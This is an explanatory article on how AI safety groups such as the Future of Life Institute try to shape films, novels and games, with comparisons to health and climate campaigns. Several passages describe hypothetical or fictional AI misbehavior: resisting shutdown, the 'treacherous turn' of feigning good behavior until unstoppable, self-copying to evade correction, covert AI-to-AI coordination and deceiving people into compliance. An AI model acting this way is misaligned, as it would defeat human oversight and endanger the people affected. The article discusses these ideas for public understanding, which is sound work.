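# Efforts by AI safety organizations to influence screenwriters, novelists and game designers

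## Why AI safety groups try to influence fiction

AI safety organizations are nonprofits, institutes and funders whose stated aim is to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some also try to change the stories told about AI in films, television, novels and games by briefing screenwriters, commissioning short films, running contests and paying for fiction. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that campaigns on AI and nuclear risk, gives one reason. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she complained about early press coverage of the institute's AI work: "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it." The Terminator is a killer robot from a film franchise that began in 1984. It serves Skynet, a military computer network that has turned on humanity.

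Javorsky's main objection is that the evil-robot picture suggests a malicious motive. People tend to imagine a powerful AI as a scheming mind with a "Machiavellian soul", Javorsky told Scientific American, but real systems have no malevolence. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an explainer by the Future of Life Institute, identifies three mistakes in the picture. The first is to worry about consciousness, since a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. The second is to worry about evil, when the institute's concern is a very competent system with the wrong goals. The third is to worry about robot bodies, which a dangerous system with an internet connection would not need. The explainer is old and its remarks on timing are outdated, but the institute still makes the same case against the evil-robot image.

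Others noticed the same pattern in the press. When FLI published an open letter on AI safety research in 2015, Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called FLI's letter remarkably even-handed and criticized CNET and BBC News for their alarming headlines about it. Three years later the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on four expert workshops, found that many British news outlets used the Terminator whenever they covered AI safety. The reasons were mostly economic, since newsrooms short of time and money use stock pictures, and familiar, sensational ones draw readers and advertising. AIhub (2024) described a similar habit in pictures of military AI, which show humanoid robots holding guns or pressing nuclear buttons. Such portrayals are not inevitable. The Royal Society noted that Japanese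 fiction, most famously Astro Boy, more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools.

### The terms behind the complaint

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. If a company tells a program to reduce the number of customer complaints and the program disables the complaint form, the program is misaligned even though the story has no villain.

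Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could out-invent human researchers, outsmart financial markets and out-argue political leaders. The Future of Life Institute compares the danger it could pose to humans with the danger a hydroelectric dam poses to ants. The people building the dam do not hate the ants whose nest lies in the valley, but they flood it anyway.

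An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, whereas humanity could recover from a pandemic that killed one person in ten.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. For example, a drone is autonomous if soldiers release it over a town and it then selects people to attack from camera images, but not if a pilot decides on every strike.

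The Terminator blurs these worries together. FLI may want an autonomous weapon banned even if it works exactly as its makers intended. The worry about a misaligned superintelligence is that it would do what nobody wanted, and it may carry no weapon. In GamesRadar+'s *James Cameron thinks AI "superintelligence" is one of three "existential threats"*, Cameron, who directed the first two Terminator films, warned of a "Terminator-style apocalypse" if governments join AI to weapons systems, including nuclear ones, because such a war would leave so little time for decisions. The Terminator image is less misleading about that narrower danger than Javorsky's complaint implies.

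### Who the actors are

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appears in most of the projects that follow, and it is much richer than the other groups that work on AI stories. It began in 2014 as a volunteer effort. Elon Musk gave early money for research grants, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a gift that InfluenceWatch, a partisan watchdog site, values at $665.8 million. Part of that gift serves as an endowment. FLI accepts no money from AI companies or governments. According to its *Finances* page, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The accounts have no line for fiction, so the amount FLI spends on stories is unknown.

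The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Annual Report 2024* (2026) lists four areas of work (policy, futures, communications and grantmaking) and heads the chapter on futures with the phrase "Power of storytelling for social change". FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* page states the purpose as steering the development of technology by circulating more hopeful visions of the future. In the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, FLI and its co-signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". That last condition helps explain why a group that lobbies governments also cares what people watch, because it makes public opinion part of the policy.

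Universities became involved in other ways. Some run permanent liaison programs that connect writers and producers with experts, usually for free. FLI has worked on a screenwriting contest with one of these programs, Hollywood, Health & Society at the University of Southern California. Arizona State University commissions fiction itself. Since 2016 its Future Tense Fiction series has paid writers for stories about near futures and asked experts to respond to each one in an essay, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* explains. In 2018 the same university and the think tank New America started a project that used science fiction as a tool for AI policy. In their announcement, New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018), they complained, much as Javorsky does, that the culture keeps recycling Isaac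 Asimov's *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*, so the complaint isn't limited to people with a particular stake in existential risk.

Small grantmakers offer sums that might cover one writer's time or one short production. Individual filmmakers and authors are also involved, some of whom work in AI safety while others share the field's concerns. In autumn 2026, the Future of Life Institute's podcast had two film guests within eight days. In *Visualizing Moloch*, Tom Cozens discussed a short film about the AI race, and in *Delisted*, Michael Patrick Clarkson discussed a film about social erasure by AI. Such interviews publicize a film but don't fund it or shape its script.

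### Who pays and who controls the script

There are five main routes into a story, and they differ most in how much say the organization has over the words.

| Route | Who pays | Who controls the script |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The adviser's institution or its donors pay for the expert's time; the studio pays for the production | The writer and the studio, who may ignore the advice |
| Commissioned film | The organization | The organization, usually together with a hired director |
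| Contest | The organizer, through prizes for finished entries | The entrant, within the organizer's brief |
| Grant | The funder, before or during the work | The creator, on a subject the funder has accepted |
| Story written by an insider | The author, in unpaid time, or a publisher | The author |

AI safety groups have the most control over the message when they commission a film. The Future of Life Institute lists videos that it produced alone or with other creators, and its best-known film, *Slaughterbots*, argues for a ban on autonomous weapons. Groups that advise writers and game designers have the least control, but the finished work may reach an audience that no nonprofit could afford to reach alone.

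Contests and grants let writers produce their own work, but the brief can determine much of its content in advance. For the BlueSky Screenwriting Competition of 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and its partners invited pilot scripts set in a positive future, with themes of racial equity, climate, peace and the beneficial use of AI. FLI's worldbuilding contest of the same year asked teams to design a coherent, detailed future world and explain how it came about. A later FLI contest, Superintelligence Imagined, offered five prizes of $10,000 for creative works that explained superintelligence and its risks. Another supplied the argument as well, offering more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media that conveyed the key ideas of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by FLI's own executive director, Anthony Aguirre.

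Grants can carry similar conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* pays online creators who cover AI risk, and since September 2026 it has prioritized a short list of topics, including loss of control over advanced systems. Its examples are mostly explainers, podcasts and newsletters rather than fiction. It requires creators to disclose the support. Without that disclosure, audiences would have no way to tell whether an opinion was commissioned.

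### The chain from intervention to policy

All five routes depend on the same sequence. An intervention has to change a script, somebody has to produce the script, an audience has to see the result, the audience's beliefs have to change, and the changed beliefs have to move policy. Any step can fail even if the others succeed, so each needs its own test. If each of the five steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would succeed about once in 32 attempts.

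The early steps between advising a writer and changing an audience's beliefs can fail without attracting notice. A showrunner may thank the expert but keep the killer robot, a prizewinning pilot script may find no studio to buy it, and a short film released online may draw only viewers who already agree with it. Organizations can count consultations, entries and views, and each count is useful for measuring its own step. But a million views is evidence about a film's audience and doesn't yet show whether the film changed anyone's beliefs.

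Public beliefs about AI are also hard to interpret. Cave and Coughlan's *Scary Robots* reports that only 42% of a nationally representative British sample could offer a plausible definition of AI, which suggests that some viewers know little about the subject when they come to a story about it. Many people worry about AI, but not always about the risks that safety groups want to publicize. The Future of Life Institute reported a poll of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. Supporters of stronger AI regulation outnumbered people satisfied with the present rules by three to one. Yet despite decades of Terminator films, the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to Seismic research reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer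 (2026).

Persuading the public may not be enough to get a law enacted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most powerful AI models. The governor vetoed it, although the Future of Life Institute counted the general public, AI experts, labor unions and well-known artists among the bill's supporters.

Fiction can also influence policymakers directly, because they watch films too. The Royal Society distinguished two ways in which a misleading story can produce bad regulation: officials respond to it because it resonates with voters, or they absorb it themselves. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, noted that policymakers brought up *The Terminator* in 2012 while debating autonomous weapons, though this doesn't show that the film changed anyone's position. Connolly (2019), in *How Hollywood Skews Our Understanding of AI*, argued that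 the image of robots threatening humanity, together with opaque government policy, had made it harder for the Pentagon to work with private technology firms. If so, fiction did affect policy, though no safety organization had planned it.

The most encouraging precedent is the public response to the asteroid threat. The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes on existential risk, has described how a comet struck Jupiter and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew wide public attention, which coincided with lasting bipartisan support for work on the threat. But the collision had already been widely covered in the news before the films came out, so the order of events doesn't show how much the films added. Ord also doubted that other risks could repeat this success.

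Evaluators need to know the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention. This is now difficult to establish for AI films. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, reported a "slew of movies about tech villains". Studios have their own reasons to make such films, so their number alone is not evidence that a safety organization influenced any of them.

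### Accuracy and persuasion

Javorsky objects that the image misrepresents where the danger lies. FLI also has to persuade a great many people to support the policy it wants. Campaigners often speak as if accurate stories would do this, but an accurate story about misalignment can fail to move its audience, and even a silly story about an asteroid can help build support for a space program.

The pseudonymous writer skluug argues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site used by many people who worry about AI risk, that the Terminator comparison is fair and that advocates should stop disowning it. In this account, the films and the case for concern share two premises: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Skynet also acts without hatred. In the first film it classes all humans as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its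 operators panic and try to shut it down. AI safety researchers call this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all resist being switched off because they can't achieve those goals once they are off.

Contrary to the usual complaint, skluug is right about Skynet's motive. The rest of the comparison is weaker, as skluug partly concedes. The time travel is absurd, and the war is roughly even, which a war against a superintelligence would not be. Javorsky's complaint, moreover, was about illustrations, and a picture of a metal skeleton with a rifle shows a menacing body but none of Skynet's reasoning.

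skluug goes on to make a more uncomfortable charge. Advocates reject the comparison, the argument runs, largely because the film sounds crazy and they do not want to sound crazy too. To choose a message for its effect on the audience and not for its truth is "fundamentally dishonest", and it may also backfire when the speaker goes on to describe something that sounds exactly like the film. The suspicion about motives is a guess. But it shows that a demand for accuracy can itself be a persuasive tactic, and an organization that corrects a screenwriter may be doing either or both.

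Accuracy and persuasion call for different evidence. An expert can check a script for errors by reading it, but measuring persuasion requires studying audiences, preferably by comparing them with people who did not see the work. Accuracy is also a more limited standard than its advocates tend to admit. Experts can agree that a misaligned system can do harm without malice, but they disagree on how likely extinction is and whether a ban on superintelligence is wise. On such questions, an "accurate" script may simply be one that reflects its sponsor's views. The Royal Society argued that controlling public narratives is "neither achievable nor desirable" and instead recommended a wider range of stories and authors and more candor about uncertainty.

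## Why realistic AI misalignment is hard to dramatize

A story about misalignment has to hold an audience before it can inform anyone, and an accurate one is hard to dramatize by ordinary methods. Requests for such stories are nevertheless common on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related discussion site. *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, a forum post from November 2024, came from someone who sympathized with the cause but struggled to picture an AI catastrophe, and who had found that colleagues, friends and family struggled too. The post asked for examples of about 500 words, each with an AI that was powerful but limited enough for a skeptical reader to accept. It also asked contributors to explain what people wanted the system for, why they had thought it worth releasing, and what the misalignment was.

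Other contributors to these forums want a feature film. The story would open in the present day, move on to developments that viewers will soon see in the news, and escalate from there. The AI would have no evil intent, but would follow its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. Advocates hope that a large audience would take the risk seriously and support research or regulation, though some doubt that the film would justify its cost. *Terminator 2* took about $520 million at the box office, but many other films draw few viewers, and a writer who must also be realistic has fewer ways to attract an audience.

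### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a reason to expect this difficulty. People who judge which futures are plausible by what they know from television, films and novels should suspect themselves of "overestimating the probability of those scenarios that make for a good story", because such scenarios feel familiar. Bostrom called this good-story bias. His example was a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no other civilization to replace it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Few people film it, so it comes to seem far-fetched.

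Bostrom's remedy was to give more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. This would shift probability toward the risks hardest to fit into "a selling narrative", and it might also raise the estimate for existential risk as a whole. The argument depends on how far fiction shapes these judgments, which Bostrom did not measure. He called the psychology of risk perception "an active but rather messy field".

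If he was right, producers have the least reason to make the stories that would do most to correct the public's picture. A reply to *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes* went further and, quoting Bostrom, called the search for a concrete story the wrong task, because most of the probability of existential catastrophe probably lies in events that would not make an intelligible story. That may be true, but someone who cannot picture any catastrophe still needs an example, and an example can be useful without being the most likely case.

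### Where the drama breaks down

Thrillers usually depend on an opponent whose motives the audience can recognize, such as greed or revenge. A misaligned system may have no such motive, and screenwriters tend to supply one. Sci-fi Interfaces (2018), a website about the technology in science fiction films, observed that AI villains are often wrong "for no reason or a silly reason", for instance because they are inherently evil or want revenge. No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* advised screenwriters that audiences no longer turn up for the standard AI villains. But the alternatives it recommended include AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which is at least as malicious as Skynet.

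Folk tales can illustrate misalignment without a villain. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?* lists the stories of King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, genies and some Jewish golems, in which a character gets exactly what he asked for but fails to foresee the consequences. A commenter on the LessWrong post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* wanted to retire the genie comparison, however, because current AI understands people's intentions reasonably well. A modern version would need a machine that understands the wish and still pursues something else.

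Suspense also requires that either side might win. A superintelligence outthinks its opponents by definition, so if the heroes' plan works, viewers have reason to doubt that the machine was so clever. If no plan can work, the writer has little material for the second half of the story. Writers usually solve this by giving the machine a convenient weakness, such as an off switch that the heroes can reach.

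The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* disputes the premise that realistic misalignment is hard to dramatize. It objects to apocalypse stories in which pure intelligence dominates without constraint, arguing that intelligence is only potential power that someone must painstakingly turn into results. On this view, a realistic machine would face delays, shortages and stubborn people, and a writer could build suspense from them. However, a machine that plans better than its opponents should also handle delays better.

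Much of what a misaligned system might do would also be invisible. It could copy itself to other servers or manipulate a market without producing anything to film. The 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* makes this invisibility part of the drama. Two AI systems conspire to take control of nuclear missiles and, as AISafety.info explains, communicate rapidly in concepts that humans cannot follow, so their creators cannot see the conspiracy forming. Viewers don't need to understand the exchange, because the film shows them that the experts don't understand it either.

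Extinction kills the characters the audience has been following and leaves nobody to mourn or rebuild. Nuclear war is easier to dramatize because it leaves survivors to follow, as in the 1983 television film *The Day After*. Bostrom saw a bias toward happy endings but named two exceptions, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Shute's characters have months before the fallout reaches them, and the novel follows them as they wait. If a superintelligence struck without warning, its victims would have no time to grasp what was happening.

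A misalignment story may also need more explanation than a story about a bank robbery, whose audience already knows what a bank is. To follow the plot, viewers may have to learn what superintelligence means, why a program would pursue a goal and why its makers could not simply unplug it. Films generally condense technical material. Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* gives the example of *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. Turing has an idea in a bar, races back to his machine and breaks the German codes in less than three minutes. Cryptographers of the period would already have known the technique, and the real work occupied thousands of people, not the team of about six shown in the film. Viewers can enjoy the film without understanding the cryptography, but a misalignment film that cut its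 explanation as severely could become another story about an evil robot.

### "Writing Doom"

Suzy Shepherd, a British filmmaker who mostly edits factual video, made these difficulties the plot of *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film from October 2024. It won the top prize in FLI's Superintelligence Imagined contest. The film is set in the writers' room of a serious television drama about British intelligence services and future technology. The executives have decided that season six's villain will be an artificial superintelligence. Jerry, the head writer, thinks this is a poor idea. Max, a newcomer who wrote popular fan fiction about the show and is studying for a doctorate in machine learning, finds the prospect frightening. They work with Gail, a technology consultant, and two younger writers, Anders and Mimi.

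The writers first dispute whether a machine can be a villain. Jerry objects that a machine cannot be evil, and Gail answers that apathy would be enough, repeating the comparison with ants in the path of a hydroelectric dam. Someone suggests that a clever machine would know what its makers meant. Gail replies that people know what their genes "meant" sex to be for and invented condoms anyway. Her argument avoids the weakness of the genie tales, because the machine she describes understands its makers but has no reason to obey them.

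Max explains misalignment through chess. A clever enough program with the goal of raising its chance of winning might seize the world's computers and electricity to study the game, and hospitals would lose power as a side effect. A judge quoted on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* contest (2024) recognized this as a chess version of the paperclip maximizer, a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up everything on Earth to make more of them.

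The writers then play a game they use to find plots. One side speaks for humanity, the other for the machine, and they trade moves. The humans ask the machine to accept new goals, and it declines. They try to change its code by force, but it has already copied itself. They propose shutting down the power grid everywhere, but nobody can say how to persuade the whole world to do that at once against an enemy it cannot see. Every human move fails, so the suspense shifts from whether humanity will win to whether Jerry will change his mind.

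When Jerry demands to know how the machine would do all this, Max doesn't know. When he plays Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, he can't predict its moves, only that he will lose. The comparison lets Shepherd keep the machine unbeatable without inventing a method for it. The argument relies heavily on this comparison, which is open to challenge. Understanding AI accepts that chess software beats people but points out that a player with her own chess software would have a much fairer fight. If millions of people had powerful AI assistants, a single rogue system would face opponents of similar ability. That answer depends on the assistants staying loyal to their users, which people who worry about misalignment doubt.

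Nobody dies in the film, because the catastrophe is only a story idea that the characters discuss. One of the writers complains that Western stories have trained people to expect every fight to be winnable, when sometimes people just lose. Jerry calls the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and do a normal AI story. Max then suggests setting the season in the present, with heroes who try to stop the race to superintelligence before anyone builds it. The characters never complete their original assignment and replace it with a story in which people can still act.

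### How Shepherd made it

In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"*, Shepherd said she set the film in a single room partly because the contest left too little time for anything complicated. The setting also suited the subject, because she had become afraid of AI by watching intelligent people follow an argument and find no way out of it, rather than through spectacle. She wanted to reproduce that experience. To prepare, she rewatched *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror doubts a case that the other eleven consider closed, and *Mass*, in which four people talk around a table.

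She gave the main conflict to Max and Jerry and described the other three characters as the "battleground" between them. They differ in age and interests so that more viewers will hear a character raise their own objection. Each also comes to the argument through something familiar. The music lover reasons that a taste for guitar riffs is an accident of evolution, and that people would not give it up for the sake of spreading their genes. To a machine with an equally arbitrary passion, destroying humanity might be like cutting down a tree to make a guitar.

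The jokes keep the film from feeling like a lecture. When Max reports that chatbots reason at undergraduate level, a colleague asks whether he has ever met an undergraduate. Shepherd doubted that someone like her mother would ask to be informed about AI, and wanted viewers to enjoy the story even if it didn't make them more interested in the subject. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, supplied one word of the dialogue, "slay", when Shepherd asked it how a member of Generation Z would express approval.

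Writing the skeptics exposed gaps in her knowledge. She had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she understood the basics, but when a character proposed turning the machine off, she wasn't sure whether that would work. Whenever she didn't understand a point, she had a character call it contrived, then read until she could write the reply. She took the Stockfish comparison from a talk, possibly one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, and copied another line from FLI's contest page.

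Two people who knew the field checked Shepherd's script. The first, a friend and AI safety researcher, went through the draft in detail, asked for a number of changes and approved the rest. Shepherd thought this settled the matter. About a week before the shoot, the second reader told her that she had left out the main point, the treacherous turn. This is the idea that a misaligned system would behave well while it was weak and reveal its real aims only when nobody could stop it. Without it, the reader found the arguments interesting but not worrying.

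Shepherd added a speech in which a five-year-old inherits a billion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Every candidate is cleverer than the child, and the dishonest ones know how to seem kind. She admitted that the speech is more "shoehorned" into the script than the rest, but it appears to have worked. *Writing Doom* (Pluimers, 2025), a post on a programmer's blog, reproduces viewers' YouTube comments, the first of which calls the comparison "a fantastic analogy". Most of the comments are about the arguments, and hardly any are about the characters. One blogger chose them, so they are weak evidence about the audience as a whole, but they suggest that some viewers remembered the explanations.

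The second reader also questioned passages that the first had praised, including the line from FLI's own page. Some of the proposed corrections were more exact, but Shepherd thought they sounded like a philosophy paper. She kept the remark that ChatGPT wants to be helpful because a person in that room would say it. She did accept one note about doubt, and Max concedes that the arguments are fuzzy, but nobody at the table has the expertise to oppose him. When the podcast's host suggested adding a second machine-learning expert as a skeptic, Shepherd answered that a short film has room for only so many elements. She also saw a temptation to include counterarguments she thought weak, just for balance, and was somewhat uneasy about making a film with a message at all. The script is accurate about why some researchers are afraid but gives less idea of how others would answer them.

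### Stories that solved part of the problem

Most of these obstacles arise when a writer wants an open fight between humanity and a fully developed superintelligence. Writers who leave out that fight have found misalignment easier to dramatize than the forum complaints suggest.

One alternative is a machine that fails at its job. Rojas argued in *Forget Skynet* (2026) that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better warning than Skynet because the real danger may be an AI that does not understand people. AISafety.info groups *2001* with *Ex Machina* and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* as films in which an AI has a harmless or useful task but is misaligned in some important way. HAL has a calm voice and a mission to protect, and its crew depends on it for air. The film can be suspenseful because HAL is not superintelligent, and the surviving astronaut manages to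 disconnect it.

A story about a slow loss of control doesn't need a battle. In *The Great Plan*, a multimedia story by the German writer Karl von Wendt and another winner of FLI's contest, a president announces a plan and the audience is ecstatic. The people who must carry it out begin to wonder what all the new data centers are for, and why nobody is allowed to ask. Von Wendt never reveals the AI's purpose, so the gap in intelligence that ruins an ordinary thriller makes this story unsettling. A contest judge quoted by FLI liked the mystery and thought it conveyed how people might follow a system blindly because it promised good results.

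Hollywood has shown more interest in people inside AI companies. Natan Dotan, a first-time screenwriter, sold a script called *Alignment* for a reported $3 million, and Film Stories reported that Joe Wright, who made *Atonement*, had signed on to direct. According to The Playlist (2025), a board member and a software engineer race to persuade their company to shut down its latest model before its market manipulations set off a global catastrophe. Film Stories compared the script with *Margin Call*, a dialogue-heavy thriller about a bank on the verge of collapse. The mortgage-backed securities in that film are as hard to picture as the inside of an AI model. In both scripts, a few people find information that is easy to dismiss and spend the next several hours trying to act on it.

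*Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's film about OpenAI, has the advantage of dramatizing real events, from the week in 2023 when the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. According to Ocula's *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?*, viewers at preview screenings saw Ilya Sutskever, a board member involved in the firing, as the hero. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found the film despairing but also exhilarating. Bogen (2026), in *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, described Andrew Garfield's Altman as scheming, so the film's malicious antagonist is a human rather than an AI.

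Shepherd's own next film, *Seat at the Table*, is also set inside a company. A girl named Eva visits her father's AI firm and imagines its flagship system as a polite, precocious boy, which gives the software a human form. The company's co-founder considers the latest version too dangerous to release, and Eva begins to wonder whether her father can control it. In a forum post announcing the film, Shepherd recalled that early drafts dwelt on the risks and became tangled. She resolved this by restoring the sense of wonder that had first drawn her to AI.

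A story can continue even after an AI completely defeats its heroes. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, according to Scraps from the Loft's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, the heroes appear to have won until one of them realizes that the AI has given them a fake happy ending to keep them compliant. The story continues only because a time traveler then goes back to the start of the night to try something else, an option real people would not have.

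These stories show that realistic misalignment is easier to dramatize than it first appears, but they leave out outcomes in which people can no longer stop the AI. HAL is beatable, and the heroes of *Alignment* can still win if they persuade the right people in time. Viewers who see many such films might conclude that somebody sensible will always notice and intervene, which would be another case of good-story bias.

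A 2024 article in Understanding AI raises a similar suspicion about the people who fear AI. It argues that their predictions already resemble film scripts, with a single moment that changes everything and one machine that acts like a comic-book supervillain. Real progress is gradual and involves many people. Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models, for example, credits or thanks 736. The article expected AI to remain a tool under close human direction, which looks less likely now that companies run models as agents. Its point about narrative still applies, because a scenario's resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against it.

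### Whether a realistic scenario could do harm

Some people who have worked out detailed catastrophes keep them private because they fear that publishing them would make them more likely. The usual reply is that whoever controls the first superintelligent systems will already know most of the disasters people can think of, because governments and technology companies spend heavily on modeling them. Almost nobody else in the audience could act on the information, the reply continues, while public alarm might lead to preventive laws. This argument is persuasive for plot outlines but less so for technical instructions, which few scripts need. A person could misuse instructions for making a pathogen, for example, without controlling a superintelligence.

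A stranger worry is that AI systems will learn from the stories. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, an AI in training encounters text about AI takeovers and takes on the role of the AI. Companies train models on enormous amounts of text, which could include a published scenario. The story illustrates how this could happen but is not evidence that it would. One more script would probably add little to decades of Terminator films and commentary on them.

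The commenter who wanted to retire the genie thought that extinction stories also seem to backfire when they become too specific. A viewer who finds one step ridiculous may reject the whole danger, but a vague threat left the forum poster unable to picture anything. In a comment that Pluimers copied, one viewer of "Writing Doom" proposed an extra scene to get around this. Max writes down one way to kill everybody and passes the paper to Gail on the condition that she never reveals the plan. Jerry accepts this condition. Gail reads the paper and agrees, horrified, that the plan would work. Jerry then asks to see the paper after all, and they refuse.

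## How health and climate campaigns work with screenwriters

Health campaigners have had an easier time with screenwriters than people who want a realistic film about misalignment, partly because the campaigners have asked for much less. In late 1988 the Harvard School of Public Health began a national campaign to make it normal for a group on a night out to have a designated driver, who agrees not to drink and takes the others home. Jay Winsten, the assistant dean who directed the campaign, asked television writers to have their characters choose one.

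### The designated-driver campaign

The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Alcohol Project* (1988) traces the idea to WBZ, a Boston television station where Winsten had helped plan announcements about drunk driving. There he and others came up with "positive peer pressure", which meant drawing attention to the sober driver rather than only warning about the drunk one. The Harvard Crimson's *SPH Joins TV Alcohol Program* reports that Winsten enlisted 13 Hollywood television studios for the national campaign. The ABC, CBS and NBC networks also took part. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes the campaign as a test of whether mass communication could quickly spread a Scandinavian custom through American society.

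Writers could meet the request with a small detail, such as a character in a bar ordering a soda because she was driving. They didn't have to lecture anyone or build a plot around a crash. More than 160 episodes included the idea, among them episodes of *Cheers*, *L.A. Law* and *The Cosby Show*, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Life of the party* (2010). That figure doesn't show how many producers declined or how prominent each reference was.

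In 1988 alcohol-related crashes killed 23,626 people in the United States, and the annual number had not fallen since 1985. Four years into the campaign it had dropped by 25 percent, or about 5,900 deaths a year. Winsten gave these figures to the Harvard Gazette. The television episodes don't account for the whole decline. The campaign also secured more than $100 million a year in donated airtime for its announcements, and bars and restaurants offered free soft drinks to drivers. The Gazette attributes the decline partly to tough laws and strict enforcement.

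Researchers would struggle to separate these causes. Network television reached the whole country at once, so no state could serve as a comparison. Deaths had been flat and then fell, which fits the timing of the campaign but would fit a new law or a police crackdown equally well. Surveys found that most Americans embraced the practice, which is better evidence that the custom spread than that it saved a particular number of lives. Some designated drivers may also have been drinking, only less than the rest of their group. Most of the favorable figures come from Harvard, which ran the campaign.

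The Harvard project's influence on other campaigners is easier to document. Traffic safety agencies in sixteen continental European countries started their own designated-driver campaigns, beginning with Belgium in 1995. Exported American television shows had helped make the idea familiar abroad. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Coca-Cola and the British government offered free soft drinks to drivers in Britain's pubs and restaurants and credited the Harvard project with inspiring them.

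### Advice and money for climate writers

Climate campaigners also offer writers help, but they have no single action to ask writers to show on screen. To address this, Good Energy, a US nonprofit that advises film and television writers on climate stories, released a free online guide in April 2022, *A Playbook for Screenwriting in the Age of Climate Change*. More than 100 film and television writers gave feedback on it. Good Energy's founder, Anna Jane Joyner, told the Associated Press that a big hurdle was that "writers were associating climate stories with apocalypse stories". Writers who make that association may see no reason to mention the climate in a hospital drama or a romantic comedy.

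The guide therefore suggests smaller additions. The Redford Center's *Good Energy Playbook* page lists cheat sheets, character profiles, solutions and projections into the future to help writers add a "climate lens" to an existing project. One of the most modest suggestions is to include solar panels in exterior shots of buildings. Nightingale quoted even this suggestion in a hostile article, *Non-profit demands Hollywood create MORE climate change content*, whose headline presented the advice as a demand.

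Joyner presents the additions as realism. In TheWrap's *Why Screenwriters Should Keep Climate Change Top of Mind in Their Scripts*, she compared a script that ignores climate change to a modern script that leaves out cell phones. Writers who want to be believed can accept this argument without sharing the political commitments of Good Energy and some of its funders. Associated Press' *Hollywood missing the drama in climate change, group says* names Bloomberg Philanthropies, the Sierra Club and the Walton Family Foundation among the playbook's backers. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Good Energy Launches Groundbreaking Resource to Help Hollywood Accurately Portray Climate Crisis* called the playbook "the industry's go-to guide" on the day it was released.

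Campaigners also reach writers through existing industry podcasts and events. Good Energy explained its approach on a popular screenwriting podcast, in an episode whose transcript August (2022) published as *Scriptnotes, Episode 547*. In July 2026 the Television Academy, which awards the Emmys, held an online session in a monthly series of sustainability workshops. According to the Television Academy's *New Strategies for Complex Climate Storytelling* (2026), Jessie Keyt, the head of screenwriting at NYU Tisch, planned to argue that the usual three-act story, in which a hero fights back against all odds, can work against climate stories. Dorothy Fortenberry, a writer on the climate drama *Extrapolations*, then joined her to discuss how working writers handle the form that audiences expect. Writers of stories about misaligned AI face the same difficulty when no hero can plausibly win.

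The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental organization, runs a Hollywood program from its communications department. According to NRDC's *Rewrite the Future* page, the program gives film and television projects access to hundreds of environmental experts, holds workshops and leads public discussions at events such as the Sundance Film Festival. Writers can bring questions about subjects as different as groundwater and wildfire insurance to the same office. A small nonprofit could not easily provide access to so many specialists.

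NRDC also pays writers through its Climate Storytelling Fellowship. The first round, in 2021, gave $10,000 each to three people with an original screenplay or pilot, according to NRDC's announcement. The sixth, which opened in August 2026, offers $20,000 each. Cleveland Film's *Industry Opportunities* (2026) explains that the money supports revision of a script that engages with climate change through its events, characters, emotions, plot or setting. A comedy in which the heat is only a nuisance could therefore qualify. By comparison, the Future of Life Institute's Superintelligence Imagined contest rewarded finished works that explained a risk.

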